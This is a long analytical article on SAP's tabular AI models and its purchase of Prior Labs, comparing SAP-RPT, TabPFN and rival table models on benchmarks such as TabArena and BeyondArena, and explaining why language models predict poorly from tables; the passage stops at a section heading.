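Suppose a company's invoice table has a column named "payment terms", with the values 14, 30 and 60. A clerk knows these are days, and that customers with 60 days tend to pay later. Without the name, the numbers could be discounts or ages. TabPFN version 2 doesn't use column names, so it has to infer from the old invoices whether the column matters.

Spinaci, Polewczyk and colleagues (2025), in *ConTextTab*, describe the research behind SAP's model, which uses the name as well:

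1. A small language model turns "payment terms" into a vector. Phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors, so "days until due" should end up nearby.
2. The software scales the number 60 to the column's usual range and turns it into another vector.
3. It adds the two vectors together to represent the cell. A 60 under "payment terms" now differs from a 60 under "discount".
4. The network passes information across columns and rows, much as TabPFN version 2 does.

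If the cell contains text, such as "60 days net", the language model converts that to a vector too. TabPFN version 2 would replace each such phrase with an arbitrary code, so the network could not relate a new phrase, such as "90 days net", to the phrases on old invoices. A vector can show that they are similar.

A column's name helps only if the network has learned how columns with such names tend to behave. Artificial tables have no meaningful names, so SAP's researchers trained ConTextTab on real tables. They used a public collection called T4 and dropped every table with fewer than 150 rows, which left 2.18 million tables. Half of these had 750 rows or fewer. Training otherwise worked much as it does for TabPFN, with the network predicting hidden values in a randomly chosen column.

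Spinaci and colleagues measured how much the words contributed by removing them from CARTE, a set of test tables with a lot of meaningful text. Replacing the column names with "col1", "col2" and so on lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and the model with the real names did better in 92% of comparisons. Replacing the text in the cells with arbitrary numbers had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by 2.7 points.

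Words help most when a company has few old invoices. A network given 50,000 invoices can learn from the outcomes that longer terms usually mean later payment, but with only 50 it helps to start with that knowledge. On tables with little meaningful text, ConTextTab was competitive with other methods but had no general advantage.

Training on real tables also has risks. The training collection may include tables that researchers later use for testing, which would make a model seem better than it is. SAP's researchers looked for the CARTE tables in T4 and found none. Column names can also be misleading. If a company has been using its "payment terms" column for something else, the name will bias the network's predictions unless there are enough old invoices to outweigh it.

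The supply of real tables is limited too. ConTextTab needed at least 100,000 tables to become competitive, but adding the rest brought diminishing returns, as did enlarging the network. Its developers concluded that they needed more varied real data. Prior Labs can generate as many artificial tables as it needs, but giving them real-world meaning is harder.

ConTextTab also handles numbers more crudely. It clips the values in each column at the 2nd and 98th percentiles, so in a table of 1,000 invoices, the 20 largest get almost the same value, even though they may be the ones the finance department cares about most.

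SAP's own tables are awkward for a model that uses column names. The payment terms column, for example, is typically named ZTERM, which a small language model probably can't interpret. SAP's data products can supply readable names, but a company that exports the raw table would have to add them itself.

TabPFN's commercial Plus models now process text too. SAP said in an announcement that version 3.5 can also handle columns with thousands of different values, such as product codes, without special preparation. This is useful, but a model can tell 5,000 product codes apart without knowing what any of the products are. SAP did not say in the announcement whether the model uses column names.

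### From SAP-RPT-1 to SAP-RPT-2.0

RPT stands for "relational pretrained transformer". SAP has developed the series quickly:

| Model | What SAP offered or added | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAP-RPT-1 | A small version for speed, a large one for accuracy and an open one for research | Introduced in November 2025 |
| SAP-RPT-1.5 | Standard and large versions, and an option called targeted context retrieval | In AI Core by July 2026 |
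| SAP-RPT-1.6 | Standard and large versions | In AI Core |
| SAP-RPT-2.0 | Detection of unusual rows, embeddings, use of several tables | Announced in October 2026 |

The standard version is the former small version, renamed. SAP used to recommend it for "basic prediction use cases" but now considers it good enough for most predictions.

SAP has published less about size limits than Prior Labs has. According to heise online's *Business AI with little training effort*, SAP's free test site limited tables to 2,073 rows and 50 columns when SAP-RPT-1 came out. The commercial versions may accept more. The research model was trained on at most 950 known rows at a time, though its developers ran it with 8,192 known rows and up to 500 columns. It did better with more rows, but the gains leveled off, and conventional methods still did best on very large tables.

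Targeted context retrieval presumably gets around the limit. If a company has a million old invoices, software can pick the few thousand most similar to the new one and give the model only those. The prediction then depends on how well the software chooses them.

Earlier versions of SAP-RPT fill in a missing value, such as a category or an amount. SAP-RPT-2.0 is also supposed to flag unusual rows, such as an invoice that someone may have entered twice. It will provide embeddings, which are vectors that other software can use, perhaps to group similar customers. Tredger reports that SAP expects the new version to reduce manual preparation by working with several tables. At present, someone who wants to include a customer's payment history usually has to calculate a figure such as "late payments last year" and add it to every invoice.

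SAP and the computer maker HPE also plan to run SAP-RPT-2.0 on the International Space Station. Bown (2026), in *From Orbit to Enterprise*, says it will run by early 2027 on an HPE computer already aboard. The model is meant to spot unusual sensor readings, predict failures and fill in missing values. It has not yet run on the station, but Mayank Shrivastava, who heads SAP's work on foundation models, called the project "proof that tabular AI on SAP works at the edge of possibility".

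Even a successful test would be weak evidence for business use, because sensor readings are mostly numbers and would hardly test SAP-RPT's use of words. A small tree model would probably use less energy than SAP-RPT to monitor a temperature sensor. SAP stresses that SAP-RPT needs about 50,000 times less energy than leading language models, but nobody would need a language model for that task.

### The reasons SAP gave

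Herzig, SAP's technology chief, said in May that SAP had built its own model to prove, for enterprise data, its conviction that the greatest opportunity lay in structured data. He said Prior Labs had a leading model on public benchmarks and one of the leading research teams, and that SAP wanted to combine that work with its own data and customers.

Sean Kask, SAP's chief AI strategy officer, gave similar reasons at a conference in Turin on October 8. *Why SAP bet €1bn on Prior Labs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to TabPFN's lead on the TabArena benchmark and its existing uses in cancer diagnosis and bank transactions. SAP had also been doing research with the model. Kask argued that the 20% of business data held in tables generates 80% of a company's value. For example, a sale may take 30 emails and end up as one row in a table. The 80% figure would be hard to measure.

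SAP's strongest reason for buying Prior Labs was its research team. SAP's own researchers left TabPFN's architecture "mostly unchanged", so SAP already depended on ideas from Hutter's group. Prior Labs had also hired people from Google, Apple, Amazon and several trading firms, whom SAP would find hard to recruit one by one.

The benchmark lead is a weaker reason, because leads in this field can be short. It is worth paying for mainly as a sign that the team can produce the next model too. Two weeks after Prior Labs' latest release, NVIDIA (2026) introduced a rival table model, Kumo Tabular, and said it set a new frontier for accuracy and efficiency. By then, Prior Labs itself had released two versions newer than the one that led in May.

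TabPFN's open-source users are useful to SAP because they find bugs, connect the model to other software and sometimes become employees. But they can keep using TabPFN without buying anything from SAP.

SAP's data and customers better explain why Prior Labs wanted to sell than why SAP wanted to buy. SAP already had both and could have offered them to a partner without buying a company.

### Licensing the model or hiring more people

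SAP had been testing TabPFN since at least February 2025 and could presumably have licensed it. The €0.4 billion it paid for Prior Labs would have covered 40 years of licensing at €10 million a year, a yearly fee larger than the venture capital Prior Labs had raised in total.

A license would also have let SAP switch when a better model appeared. SAP offers a choice of models for other kinds of AI. It says users of Joule Studio, its tool for building agents, can choose from more than 70. Table models are also no longer rare. BARC's *Tabular Foundation Models Are Having Their Moment. Should You Pay Attention?* describes TabH2O, a model from the AutoML company H2O.ai that was also trained on millions of artificial tables.

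But a license could have protected only SAP's access to existing versions of the model. SAP could hardly have dictated what the lab's researchers worked on next, and a competitor could have bought Prior Labs and turned their research toward its own products. This argument is strong if SAP expects to build table models into most of its products, but weak if it only wants to offer customers a good one.

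SAP could instead have expanded its own team. Computing would not have been an obstacle. SAP's researchers trained ConTextTab on a single H100 chip in at most 12 days, which would cost less than €1,000 at a rental price of €3 an hour, though they must have spent more on experiments before the final run. Bigger networks and more tables from the same collection hardly helped, so they needed new ideas or different data.

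For €0.4 billion, SAP could have employed 100 researchers for four years at €1 million a year each. This comparison leaves out the billion promised for research, because SAP could have spent that on its own laboratory. But hiring would not have given SAP a group that had already worked together on four years of TabPFN models, and Kask said that SAP had started only a couple of years ago.

There is also a technical case for joining the two teams, since SAP knows how to use the words in real tables and Prior Labs knows how to train on artificial ones. Spinaci and colleagues call it an open question how to get a model trained on artificial tables to use the meaning of words. A model that combined both approaches could start from the meaning of "payment terms" and still handle unusual numerical patterns.

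SAP had not announced such a model by the end of October and still presented SAP-RPT and TabPFN as separate families. The analyst firm Futurum warns in *SAP Completes Prior Labs Acquisition to Advance Structured Data AI* that SAP should use the purchase to speed up deployment instead of duplicating research. Keeping both families makes sense for a while because customers already use them, but SAP will have paid a lot for a second product if the teams never combine their methods.

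### Customers' data and training

SAP's data could be worth more to Prior Labs than SAP's money, if the lab is allowed to train on it. Making a prediction does not change the parameters of SAP-RPT or TabPFN, so it cannot pass anything from one company's invoices to another customer. But a future model trained on those invoices could learn one supplier's payment patterns and use them in predictions for that supplier's competitors.

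At its TechEd conference in October, SAP said that it "does not share customer data with anyone to train or improve large language models". That statement may not cover SAP-RPT or TabPFN, since neither is a large language model. SAP also wouldn't need to share data with anyone to train its own model. Prior Labs is a separate legal entity that SAP owns, so it is unclear whether giving data to the lab would count as sharing.

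SAP's researchers have previously used records from customers' ERP systems to build two public datasets, SALT and SALT-KG, which SAP lists in its *Featured research*. SAP presumably had the customers' permission and removed sensitive details. ConTextTab, however, needed only public tables. VentureBeat describes SAP-RPT-1 as having business knowledge "out of the box", but a model could get that knowledge from public tables, invented business records or customers' data.

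When it announced the purchase, SAP promised predictions "with GDPR compliance", but gave no terms for training on customers' data. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers personal data, so it would not stop a model from learning a company's profit margins or how often its suppliers deliver late. Customers would need to know whether SAP asks for consent before training, what it removes from the tables and what happens if they change their minds. Withdrawing after training is difficult because there is no simple way to remove one company's influence from a model's parameters.

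### What customers could use by December 2026

Customers could use both TabPFN-3.5 Plus and SAP-RPT-1.6 through AI Core. They could also try SAP-RPT free on the test site, and researchers could download an open version for non-commercial work. When SAP announced SAP-RPT-2.0 on October 27, it still described the model's new abilities in the future tense.

SAP also describes a planning tool for S/4HANA Cloud that uses TabPFN to forecast demand for each product. A planner can correct the forecast for any period before it goes to the system that works out which materials the company needs. The tool stores the corrections separately, so the company can later check whether they improved on the model's forecast.

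SAP generally recommends SAP-RPT for SAP business data and TabPFN for any table. A table of SAP invoices fits both descriptions, so the guidance doesn't help much there. The way the models work suggests trying SAP-RPT first when there are few old rows and a lot of meaningful text, and TabPFN first when the table is large or mostly numerical. Testing both on the company's most recent invoices is safer.

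SAP plans a service for late 2026 that will automatically select the example rows and the model, then return the predictions. A company should still check the results, since the best rows and model depend on which errors cost it the most.

Cost is harder to compare because SAP's product page for SAP-RPT lists several ways to pay but no price per prediction, and SAP gave no price when it announced TabPFN-3.5 Plus. A company would have to get quotes for both and include the cost of sending or storing the old rows.

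There is even less evidence from customers. SAP named no customer when it released TabPFN-3.5 Plus, and Kask's examples of cancer diagnosis and bank transactions are of work Prior Labs was doing before the purchase. SAP does seem to know what to measure. In *SAP's Tabular AI model is built for business data*, sponsored content on Axios, Herzig listed error rates against a baseline, problems avoided, cost per prediction and the time until an investment pays for itself. The footnote to the prediction-quality claims on the SAP-RPT product page refers to a hypothetical consumer-goods company with €1 billion in revenue and 2,000 employees.

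## How accurate the models are, and how that is measured

On small and medium-sized tables, the best tabular foundation models are now modestly more accurate than tree-based methods tuned for hours. On the main public benchmark, TabPFN-2.6, the version SAP cited in May 2026, had errors roughly 5% smaller than those of well-tuned trees, and TabPFN-3.5 had errors roughly 10% smaller. Conventional methods are still more accurate on many very large tables and on records from customers or sites that are new to the model. SAP's own model was less accurate than tree-based methods in an outside test on imitation SAP data.

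### How TabArena compares methods

SAP's evidence for its fourth premise came from the benchmark *TabArena*. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built it by reviewing 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and keeping 51. They rejected duplicates, tables with no real prediction task, and data with quality or license problems, among others. The remaining datasets include one on bankruptcies among Polish companies and one on contaminants in hazelnut spread. The outcome to predict is a category in 38 datasets and a number in 13.

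Each dataset goes through the same procedure:

1. Software divides the rows at random into three equal parts.
2. Each method receives the outcomes for two parts and predicts them for the third. Each part takes a turn as the third.
3. The software repeats this with new random divisions, ten times in all for tables with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times for the others.

That makes 30 tests for a small table, nine for a larger one and 816 altogether.

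In each test, the software tries a conventional method's default settings and 200 random alternatives, with up to an hour for each. It then keeps the best settings or combines several of the resulting models. A tabular foundation model usually gets no such tuning and just receives the rows with known outcomes.

For outcomes with two categories, such as whether an invoice is paid late or on time, TabArena measures accuracy with ROC AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen late invoice a higher risk than a randomly chosen on-time one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For numbers such as days late, TabArena uses root mean squared error, which penalizes a few large misses more than many small ones.

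### What an Elo lead means

TabArena summarizes the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess. It compares every pair of methods on every test and finds the ratings that best fit the wins and losses. An untuned random forest, an older tree method, gets 1,000 points. If one method is d points ahead of another, its expected share of wins is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Elo lead | Expected share of wins |
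| --- | --- |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 420 | 92% |

These percentages don't measure how much more accurate the winner is. In *TabOmics*, López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026) compared their small table model with TabPFN-3.5 on 46 very wide tables, many of which contained molecular data on cancer. Their model won on 32 of them, or 70%, which would correspond to an Elo lead of about 145 points. But its average ROC AUC was 0.943, compared with 0.942 for TabPFN-3.5.

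TabArena has a second measure, improvability, which does take the size of errors into account. It is the share of a method's error that would disappear if the method did as well as the best one on the same data, so lower is better. If a method's error is 10 days and the best method's is 9, the first method's improvability is 10%.

Improvability can also mislead when a problem is nearly solved. If one model has a ROC AUC of 0.998 and the best has 0.999, their errors are 0.002 and 0.001, so the first has an improvability of 50%.

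Ratings from different publications are also hard to compare, because they depend on which methods are included. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) gives TabPFN-3 a rating of 1,729 among 37 methods, while Prior Labs gives it 1,631 among 89. The gaps between models are more stable. Google's TabFM is about 150 points ahead of TabPFN-3 in both sets of ratings.

### TabPFN-2.6 and the four-hour claim

In May, SAP claimed that TabPFN-2.6 led TabArena and instantly matched an AutoML system that runs for four hours.

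In ratings that Prior Labs published in September, TabPFN-2.6 led TabICLv2, an open model from a French research group, by only 14 points (1,579 to 1,565). That lead means winning 52% of comparisons, and each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points. TabICLv2 did slightly better on improvability, where lower is better, with 11.8% against 12.3%. The paper *TabICLv2* had already called that model the new state of the art.

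The second claim was close to true for the AutoML software of the time. The usual comparison is AutoGluon, an open-source system that began at Amazon. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a report on the electronics company Xiaomi's table model, rates models on the 13 datasets with numerical outcomes. AutoGluon 1.5, in its most thorough setting, scores 1,776 points and TabPFN-2.6 scores 1,741, so AutoGluon would beat TabPFN-2.6 about 55% of the time.

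The claim does not hold for AutoGluon 1.6. In the September ratings, which cover all 51 datasets, version 1.6 is 158 points ahead of TabPFN-2.6 and would win 71% of the time. On the 15 largest datasets, it would win 87% of the time. AutoGluon 1.6 includes tabular foundation models, so the result partly reflects such models beating an older one with the help of AutoML.

AutoGluon also seldom seems to reach the four-hour limit. In Prior Labs' timings, version 1.6 typically took about 12 seconds per 1,000 rows. At that rate, a table with 10,000 rows would take two minutes.

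### TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5

In May, Prior Labs reported from its own tests that TabPFN-3, without tuning, beat every other single model on TabArena. In Thinking mode, it was more than 200 points ahead of all models from other developers, and 420 points ahead on the largest datasets. It also beat AutoGluon 1.5 in less than a tenth of the time. By September, AutoGluon 1.6 was level with TabPFN-3 in Thinking mode and about 106 points ahead of the ordinary mode.

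TabPFN-3.5 regained the lead. The following results are from Prior Labs, which ran its own models and took most of the other models' accuracy results from the public benchmark. The times are medians per 1,000 rows.

| Method | Elo | Improvability | Time to prepare | Time to predict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFN-3.5, Thinking mode | 1,910 | 4.8% | 2.0 s | 1.5 s |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,866 | 7.0% | 1.8 s | 0.4 s |
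| TabFM (Google) | 1,780 | 6.1% | 17.1 s | 7.0 s |
| TabPFN-3.5-Fast | 1,780 | 8.3% | 0.8 s | 0.2 s |
| EXAONE Tabular (LG) | 1,747 | 9.0% | 1.9 s | 0.6 s |
| AutoGluon 1.6 | 1,737 | 8.8% | 11.6 s | 0.6 s |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 1,579 | 12.3% | 5.5 s | 0.6 s |
| RealMLP (neural network), tuned | 1,474 | 14.3% | 2,951 s | 12.0 s |
| LightGBM (trees), tuned | 1,404 | 16.4% | 417 s | 2.6 s |
| CatBoost (trees), untuned | 1,355 | 16.9% | 5.9 s | 0.02 s |

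TabPFN-3.5 is 462 points ahead of tuned LightGBM, which means it wins about 93% of comparisons. By a rough estimate from the improvability figures, if the best method's error on a typical dataset is 100, LightGBM's is about 120, TabPFN-2.6's about 114 (5% lower than LightGBM's) and TabPFN-3.5's about 108 (10% lower). If a company misjudges payment dates by ten days on average, TabPFN-3.5 might reduce that to nine.

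Whether a one-day improvement in accuracy is worth paying for depends on how the company uses the prediction. A bank that sets aside capital against late payments might save a lot, while a company that uses the prediction only to decide which customers to call first might save almost nothing.

The table also suggests that conventional methods don't always need hours of tuning. CatBoost with its default settings takes about six seconds per 1,000 rows, and its errors are only about 1% larger than the tuned version's. TabPFN's advantage over untuned CatBoost is therefore mostly accuracy, since a company could have a decent tree model almost as quickly as a TabPFN prediction, and each later prediction would take a twentieth as long as TabPFN's.

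TabFM makes larger errors than TabPFN-3.5 on most datasets but has a lower improvability. Prior Labs attributes this to the Polish bankruptcy and hazelnut spread datasets, on which both models have a ROC AUC above 0.997. The explanation is fair, but it means that two easy datasets can determine which model has the lower average over 51.

The Elo formula also only approximates how often one model beats another. Prior Labs counted the actual wins for TabPFN-3.5 in Thinking mode. It won 82% of the time against AutoGluon 1.6, compared with the 73% implied by the ratings. Against TabFM+, a more elaborate version of Google's model, it won 57% of the time, compared with an implied 62%.

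### The rivals

Google released TabFM on June 30, eight weeks after SAP announced the purchase of Prior Labs. Kong and Das (2026) explain in *Introducing TabFM* that Google trained the model on hundreds of millions of artificial tables. They tested it on TabArena themselves. Google planned to build TabFM into BigQuery, where a user could get a prediction with one SQL command. SAP has connected Business Data Cloud to BigQuery, so SAP's customers could use Google's model on SAP data without buying TabPFN.

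By the end of October, NVIDIA's Kumo Tabular had overtaken TabPFN-3.5. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a snapshot of the TabArena leaderboard from that month and lists the Kumo models first in the leading group, followed by TabPFN-3.5, TabFM and Causilo, another newcomer. On BeyondArena, a harder benchmark, the best Kumo model has about 1,429 points and TabPFN-3.5 has 1,377. With that 52-point lead, the Kumo model would win 57% of comparisons with TabPFN-3.5.

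Even Kumo may not be the most accurate on every measure. *OrionMoE-v1.0* (2026) reports an improvability (lower is better) of 3.6% for the largest Kumo model and 2.1% for LimiX-2 on the TabArena datasets whose outcomes are categories.

No model is clearly the fastest. According to *OrionMoE-v1.0*, the largest Kumo model takes about 2.8 seconds per 1,000 rows to prepare and 0.3 seconds to predict, and the medium one takes about half as long. In Prior Labs' timings, TabPFN-3.5's total falls between those of these two Kumo models, but the two teams may have used different hardware. The smallest Kumo model, TabPFN-3.5-Fast and TabICLv2 each take about a second in total.

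Building a competitive model now takes little computing power. Cheng and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Bairong, started from TabICLv2 and trained their model, TabAbax, on eight chips in two to three weeks. It scores 1,676 points on TabArena, 50 more than TabPFN-3. For numerical outcomes, two thirds of the improvement over TabICLv2 came from better artificial tables, with no change to the network. Other teams are evidently finding good ways to make these tables without access to Prior Labs' secret generator.

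Prior Labs also has unusual influence over the benchmarks. Five of the seven people who wrote the TabArena paper are listed as contributors to TabPFN-3.5, and two of them also maintain AutoGluon, the main AutoML comparison. There is no sign that they have favored TabPFN. The code and data are public, developers at competing companies use them, and a competitor's model now ranks ahead of theirs on the leaderboard. A subtler problem is that any developer can try many versions of a model on the public test tables and release the one that happens to do best.

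### Records that change over time

TabArena includes only tables for which a random split makes sense. Much business prediction is different, because a company has to predict the future from the past.

If a customer runs out of money in June, a random split puts some of its June invoices among the known rows and others among the test rows. The model can learn from the known invoices that the customer has stopped paying, and then predict the others correctly. This leaks information from the future into the test, because in May, when the company needed the warning, it had no June invoices to learn from.

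Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues built BeyondArena to cover such cases. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two analysts with the same table of transactions. One looks for fraud among past transactions and can test a model with a random split. The other blocks fraud as it happens and must test the model on transactions later than all those used to train it.

BeyondArena has 142 datasets, each with between 100 and a million training rows. Some are split by date. Others are split by group, so a model has to make predictions for a hospital or country that was not in its training data. A company faces the same problem when it buys a competitor and wants to predict which of the competitor's customers will pay late.

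The first results, from June, compared TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and a third table model with eight conventional methods. At least one table model was clearly better than every conventional method on half the datasets and level on another 20%. Conventional methods were clearly better on the other 42 datasets (30%).

Once *Beyond IID* allowed for size, the table models did significantly worse only on datasets with more than 100,000 rows or when predicting for new groups. Order in time was not the main reason they did worse on datasets split by date, more than half of which also had over 100,000 rows. This is better news for SAP than the raw ranking, since most companies care about future invoices and many have tables below that size.

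These results deserve some trust because several of the researchers work at Prior Labs and were reporting weaknesses in their own models. The researchers tried only 25 random settings for each conventional method, so more tuning might have made the table models look worse by comparison.

Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on BeyondArena among the methods it compared, although tuned neural networks remain ahead on new groups, records ordered in time and large tables. When Prior Labs excludes tables above 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional methods on new groups and records ordered in time. Its lead over tuned LightGBM is also much smaller on BeyondArena than on TabArena. In the October ratings, the BeyondArena lead is 227 points, which corresponds to winning about 79% of comparisons, compared with 93% on TabArena.

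The result for new groups depends on a change Prior Labs made to the procedure. BeyondArena removes the column that identifies the group, such as a hospital's number, from some of these tables. Prior Labs put it back for TabPFN, which raised TabPFN-3.5 from ninth place to fourth on grouped data, and from sixth to first when the large tables are excluded. Prior Labs argues that conventional methods already benefit from the groups during tuning. That is plausible, but Prior Labs used only those methods' default settings when it checked whether the column helped them.

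Forecasting, which relies mainly on the past values of a series, is a separate problem. Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3.5 on 100 forecasting tasks, and it came sixth, behind specialized models such as TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2. That is a respectable result for a model with no special training in forecasting. But SAP's planning tool uses TabPFN to forecast demand, and a specialized model might be a better choice there.

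### Large tables, linked tables and rare events

A large retailer can record a million sales in a day, while the largest TabArena dataset has about 150,000 rows. Prior Labs said in May that TabPFN-3 beat trees tuned for eight hours on tables with up to a million rows and 200 columns. But *Beyond IID* found that the same model did much worse than conventional methods on 22 datasets with more than 100,000 rows. Both results may be correct, since BeyondArena also includes tuned neural networks and tables with new groups. Trees or a neural network might be more accurate on a table of that size, so a company would need to test them.

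Most company data is also spread across several linked tables. To predict a late payment, a model may need the customer's orders, complaints and past invoices. Prior Labs' software for such data, TabPFN-Rel, ranked first among 12 methods on a benchmark of 21 tasks, but it beat the best competing model on only 57% of them. Researchers at Prior Labs helped create that benchmark too.

Kumo says that KumoRFM, its model for linked tables, beats TabPFN by 89% to 75% on SALT, SAP's public dataset of ERP records. But on the same page, Kumo attributes the 75% to data scientists using XGBoost, a tree method, so the comparison does not measure TabPFN. Kumo also says that combining linked tables into one creates an accuracy ceiling "no algorithm can overcome". Combining tables can lose information, but how much depends on the columns added. For example, a column for each customer's late payments last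 year may keep most of what matters. Prior Labs' benchmark leaves out KumoRFM, so neither company has published a fair comparison of the two models.

When fraud or another predicted event is rare, most of the cases a model flags can be false alarms, even if the model ranks cases well. Suppose 100 of 10,000 invoices are fraudulent. A model with a ROC AUC of about 0.9 might flag 80 of them, along with 5% of the 9,900 legitimate ones, or 495. Only about 14% of the flagged invoices would then be fraudulent, and someone would have to check all 575. TabArena's rankings don't measure this workload, so a company should count the false alarms in its own data.

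Cheng and colleagues mention a related weakness in their training software, which discards artificial tables whose outcomes are too hard to predict. Real tables often have weak signals and a lot of noise, so a model trained this way may do worse on them. Fraud and machine failures are typical examples of hard-to-predict outcomes.

### SAP-RPT-1 on imitation SAP tables

Most of these tests concern TabPFN. The fullest outside test of SAP's own model is from February 2026, when Amit Lal of Microsoft compared SAP-RPT-1 with three tree methods. As Lal (2026), in *Evaluating SAP RPT-1 for Enterprise Business Process Prediction*, explains, real customers' records are confidential, so Lal generated artificial ones with the structure of SAP tables:

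- 5,000 sales records, for forecasting demand
- 3,000 records of materials and suppliers, for finding faulty entries
- 4,000 customer invoices, for predicting payment risk (low, medium or high) and the number of days until payment

Lal divided each table into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. The tree methods were XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, with 50 rounds of tuning. SAP-RPT-1 had no tuning. Trees won all four tasks:

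| Task | Measure | SAP-RPT-1 | Best tree method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty entries | ROC AUC | 0.912 | 0.948 |
| Payment risk | ROC AUC | 0.891 | 0.935 |
| Demand | R² | 0.781 | 0.892 |
| Days until payment | R² | 0.812 | 0.901 |

R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. SAP-RPT-1's predictions of payment dates were wrong by 6.2 days on average, compared with 4.5 days for XGBoost. Lal concludes that SAP-RPT-1 reaches 91–96% of the tree-based models' accuracy, but the figures in the table work out to 88% for demand.

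SAP-RPT-1 came closest to XGBoost with very little data. When Lal used only 100 known records to find faulty entries, SAP-RPT-1 scored 0.856 and XGBoost scored 0.871. XGBoost benefited more from additional records, and its lead grew from 0.015 to 0.036 with 2,048 records.

The speed advantage was also smaller than "zero training time" suggests. XGBoost took about 45 seconds to train for the faulty entries. SAP-RPT-1 needed no training, but took about 28 seconds to predict from 2,048 known records, so running predictions twice would take longer with SAP-RPT-1. Lal suggests using it to find out quickly whether something is predictable, then building tree models for the most important cases.

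The test disadvantaged SAP-RPT-1 in some ways. Lal used the free research version with at most 2,048 known records at a time, while the tree-based models could learn from all 4,000 in the demand task. The large commercial version accepts up to 65,536. Artificial records may also lack the real-world meaning that SAP-RPT-1 is supposed to get from words, and a simple rule for generating them could suit tree-based models particularly well.

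The invoice data has columns for the number of days an invoice is overdue and the number of reminders the company has sent. Neither is known when the company issues the invoice, and both may partly reveal the payment date. All the methods had the same columns, so their ranking may still hold, but their accuracy on new invoices would probably be lower.

SAP has since released versions 1.5 and 1.6, which may do better. Prior Labs has compared TabPFN-3.5 with published results for ConTextTab, the research model behind SAP-RPT-1, on 108 tables that contain text. SAP designed ConTextTab for such tables, but every version of TabPFN-3.5 did better, including those that convert text to numbers just by counting words. A customer whose tables contain a lot of text therefore has good reason to test TabPFN as well as SAP-RPT, along with an untuned CatBoost model, which takes only minutes to try.

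## Do business predictions need something other than a language model?

Good predictions from tables need a statistical model, but an AI agent can now train one itself. SAP's premise that language models predict poorly from tables could mean any of three things:

- A language model predicts badly when it reads the rows as text.
- It still predicts badly after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task.
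- An AI agent built on a language model cannot get good predictions by any means.

Experiments largely support SAP's view of language models that read table rows as text. Fine-tuning helps these models, although a table model beat a fine-tuned language model at forecasting company earnings. SAP's claim about agents is wrong, because an agent can train gradient-boosted trees or use a table model as a tool.

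### Reading the rows as text

Suppose an employee pastes 500 paid invoices and 50 open ones into a chatbot that cannot run code, and asks which of the open ones will be late.

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 this way on 11 small datasets. Claude averaged 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the score for always guessing the most common outcome and 1 is the score of the best of eight conventional methods.

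They had first checked whether Claude already knew the datasets, by hiding every row with a particular outcome. A method that learns only from the rows it receives can never predict an outcome missing from them. Claude recovered the hidden outcomes almost perfectly for two famous datasets, on irises and breast cancer, so it must have memorized those datasets.

Researchers often blame the way language models read numbers. A model splits text into pieces called tokens, and it might read 48250.75 as "482", "50", "." and "75". It then has to work out that this amount is close to 47900, whereas TabPFN receives each number as a quantity. Spinaci and colleagues, who developed ConTextTab at SAP, add that cells take up different numbers of tokens, which makes the columns harder to distinguish, and that the order of rows and columns can change the prediction.

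Garnelo and Czarnecki tested several such explanations:

- Rounding the numbers to one decimal place made no difference. Even short numbers consist of tokens, so this rules out long decimals as the cause but not tokens altogether.
- When the answers were in one of the columns, Claude found and copied them almost perfectly, even among 60 other columns. It can evidently read a table.
- Asking for a half or a quarter as many predictions at a time did not help.

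The number of columns did matter. Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced each table's columns with random mixtures of them, using anywhere from one mixture up to the original number of columns. With more columns, the conventional methods did equally well or better, while Claude did worse. With 16 or more, Claude usually did no better than guessing the most common outcome. The same thing happened when they spread two columns of information over as many as 64, even though the extra columns made the problem no harder. The cause is still unknown.

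Garnelo works at Fundamental, which makes a competing table model, and Anthropic has since released newer language models. But the limit on rows follows from how many tokens each value takes. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate about eight, so a model that accepts a million tokens has room for about 6,250 invoices with 20 columns each. A table of 100,000 invoices would need 16 million tokens, which would cost about $80 each time the table was processed at Opus 4.6 prices.

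Language models' probabilities are also unreliable. If a model gives each of 100 invoices a 30% risk of late payment, about 30 should turn out late. If only ten do, a company that relies on the model will set aside three times as much money for late payments as it needs. *Honest Small Decision Models for Finance* (2026) measured the gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes for open language models with up to 32 billion parameters predicting market moves. The probabilities were off by 14 to 36 percentage points on average, and no model predicted the moves better than chance. Market moves are hard for any method to predict, but a good model would have given probabilities that reflected its uncertainty.

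Larger models have trouble too. In *VRLLM* (2026), leading language models had to find about 1,000 target transactions among 10,000. None could identify any at the low false-alarm rate the task required. The models received column names and values but no examples with known outcomes, so they had less information than TabPFN normally gets.

A language model is most useful when few or no outcomes are known. A company entering a new country has no payment history there, but a language model has already learned that longer payment terms usually mean later payment. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of such research, concludes that the advantage is narrow and that trees overtake language models as known outcomes accumulate, while using much less computing power. The advantage also depends on having text in the data. *PHBench* (2026) removed names and descriptions from data on startups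 and tested predictions of which ones would raise funding. With only numbers left, trees did much better than untuned language models.

Language models sometimes beat tree-based models. *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen* (2026) compares methods on eight tasks with linked tables, such as predicting which customers will stop buying from a shop. Two language models had average ROC AUCs of 0.65 and 0.66, compared with 0.59 for LightGBM, which is tree-based, and 0.77 for TabPFN-Rel. LightGBM may have scored so low because nobody had summarized the linked tables for it.

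### Fine-tuning and the earnings forecasts

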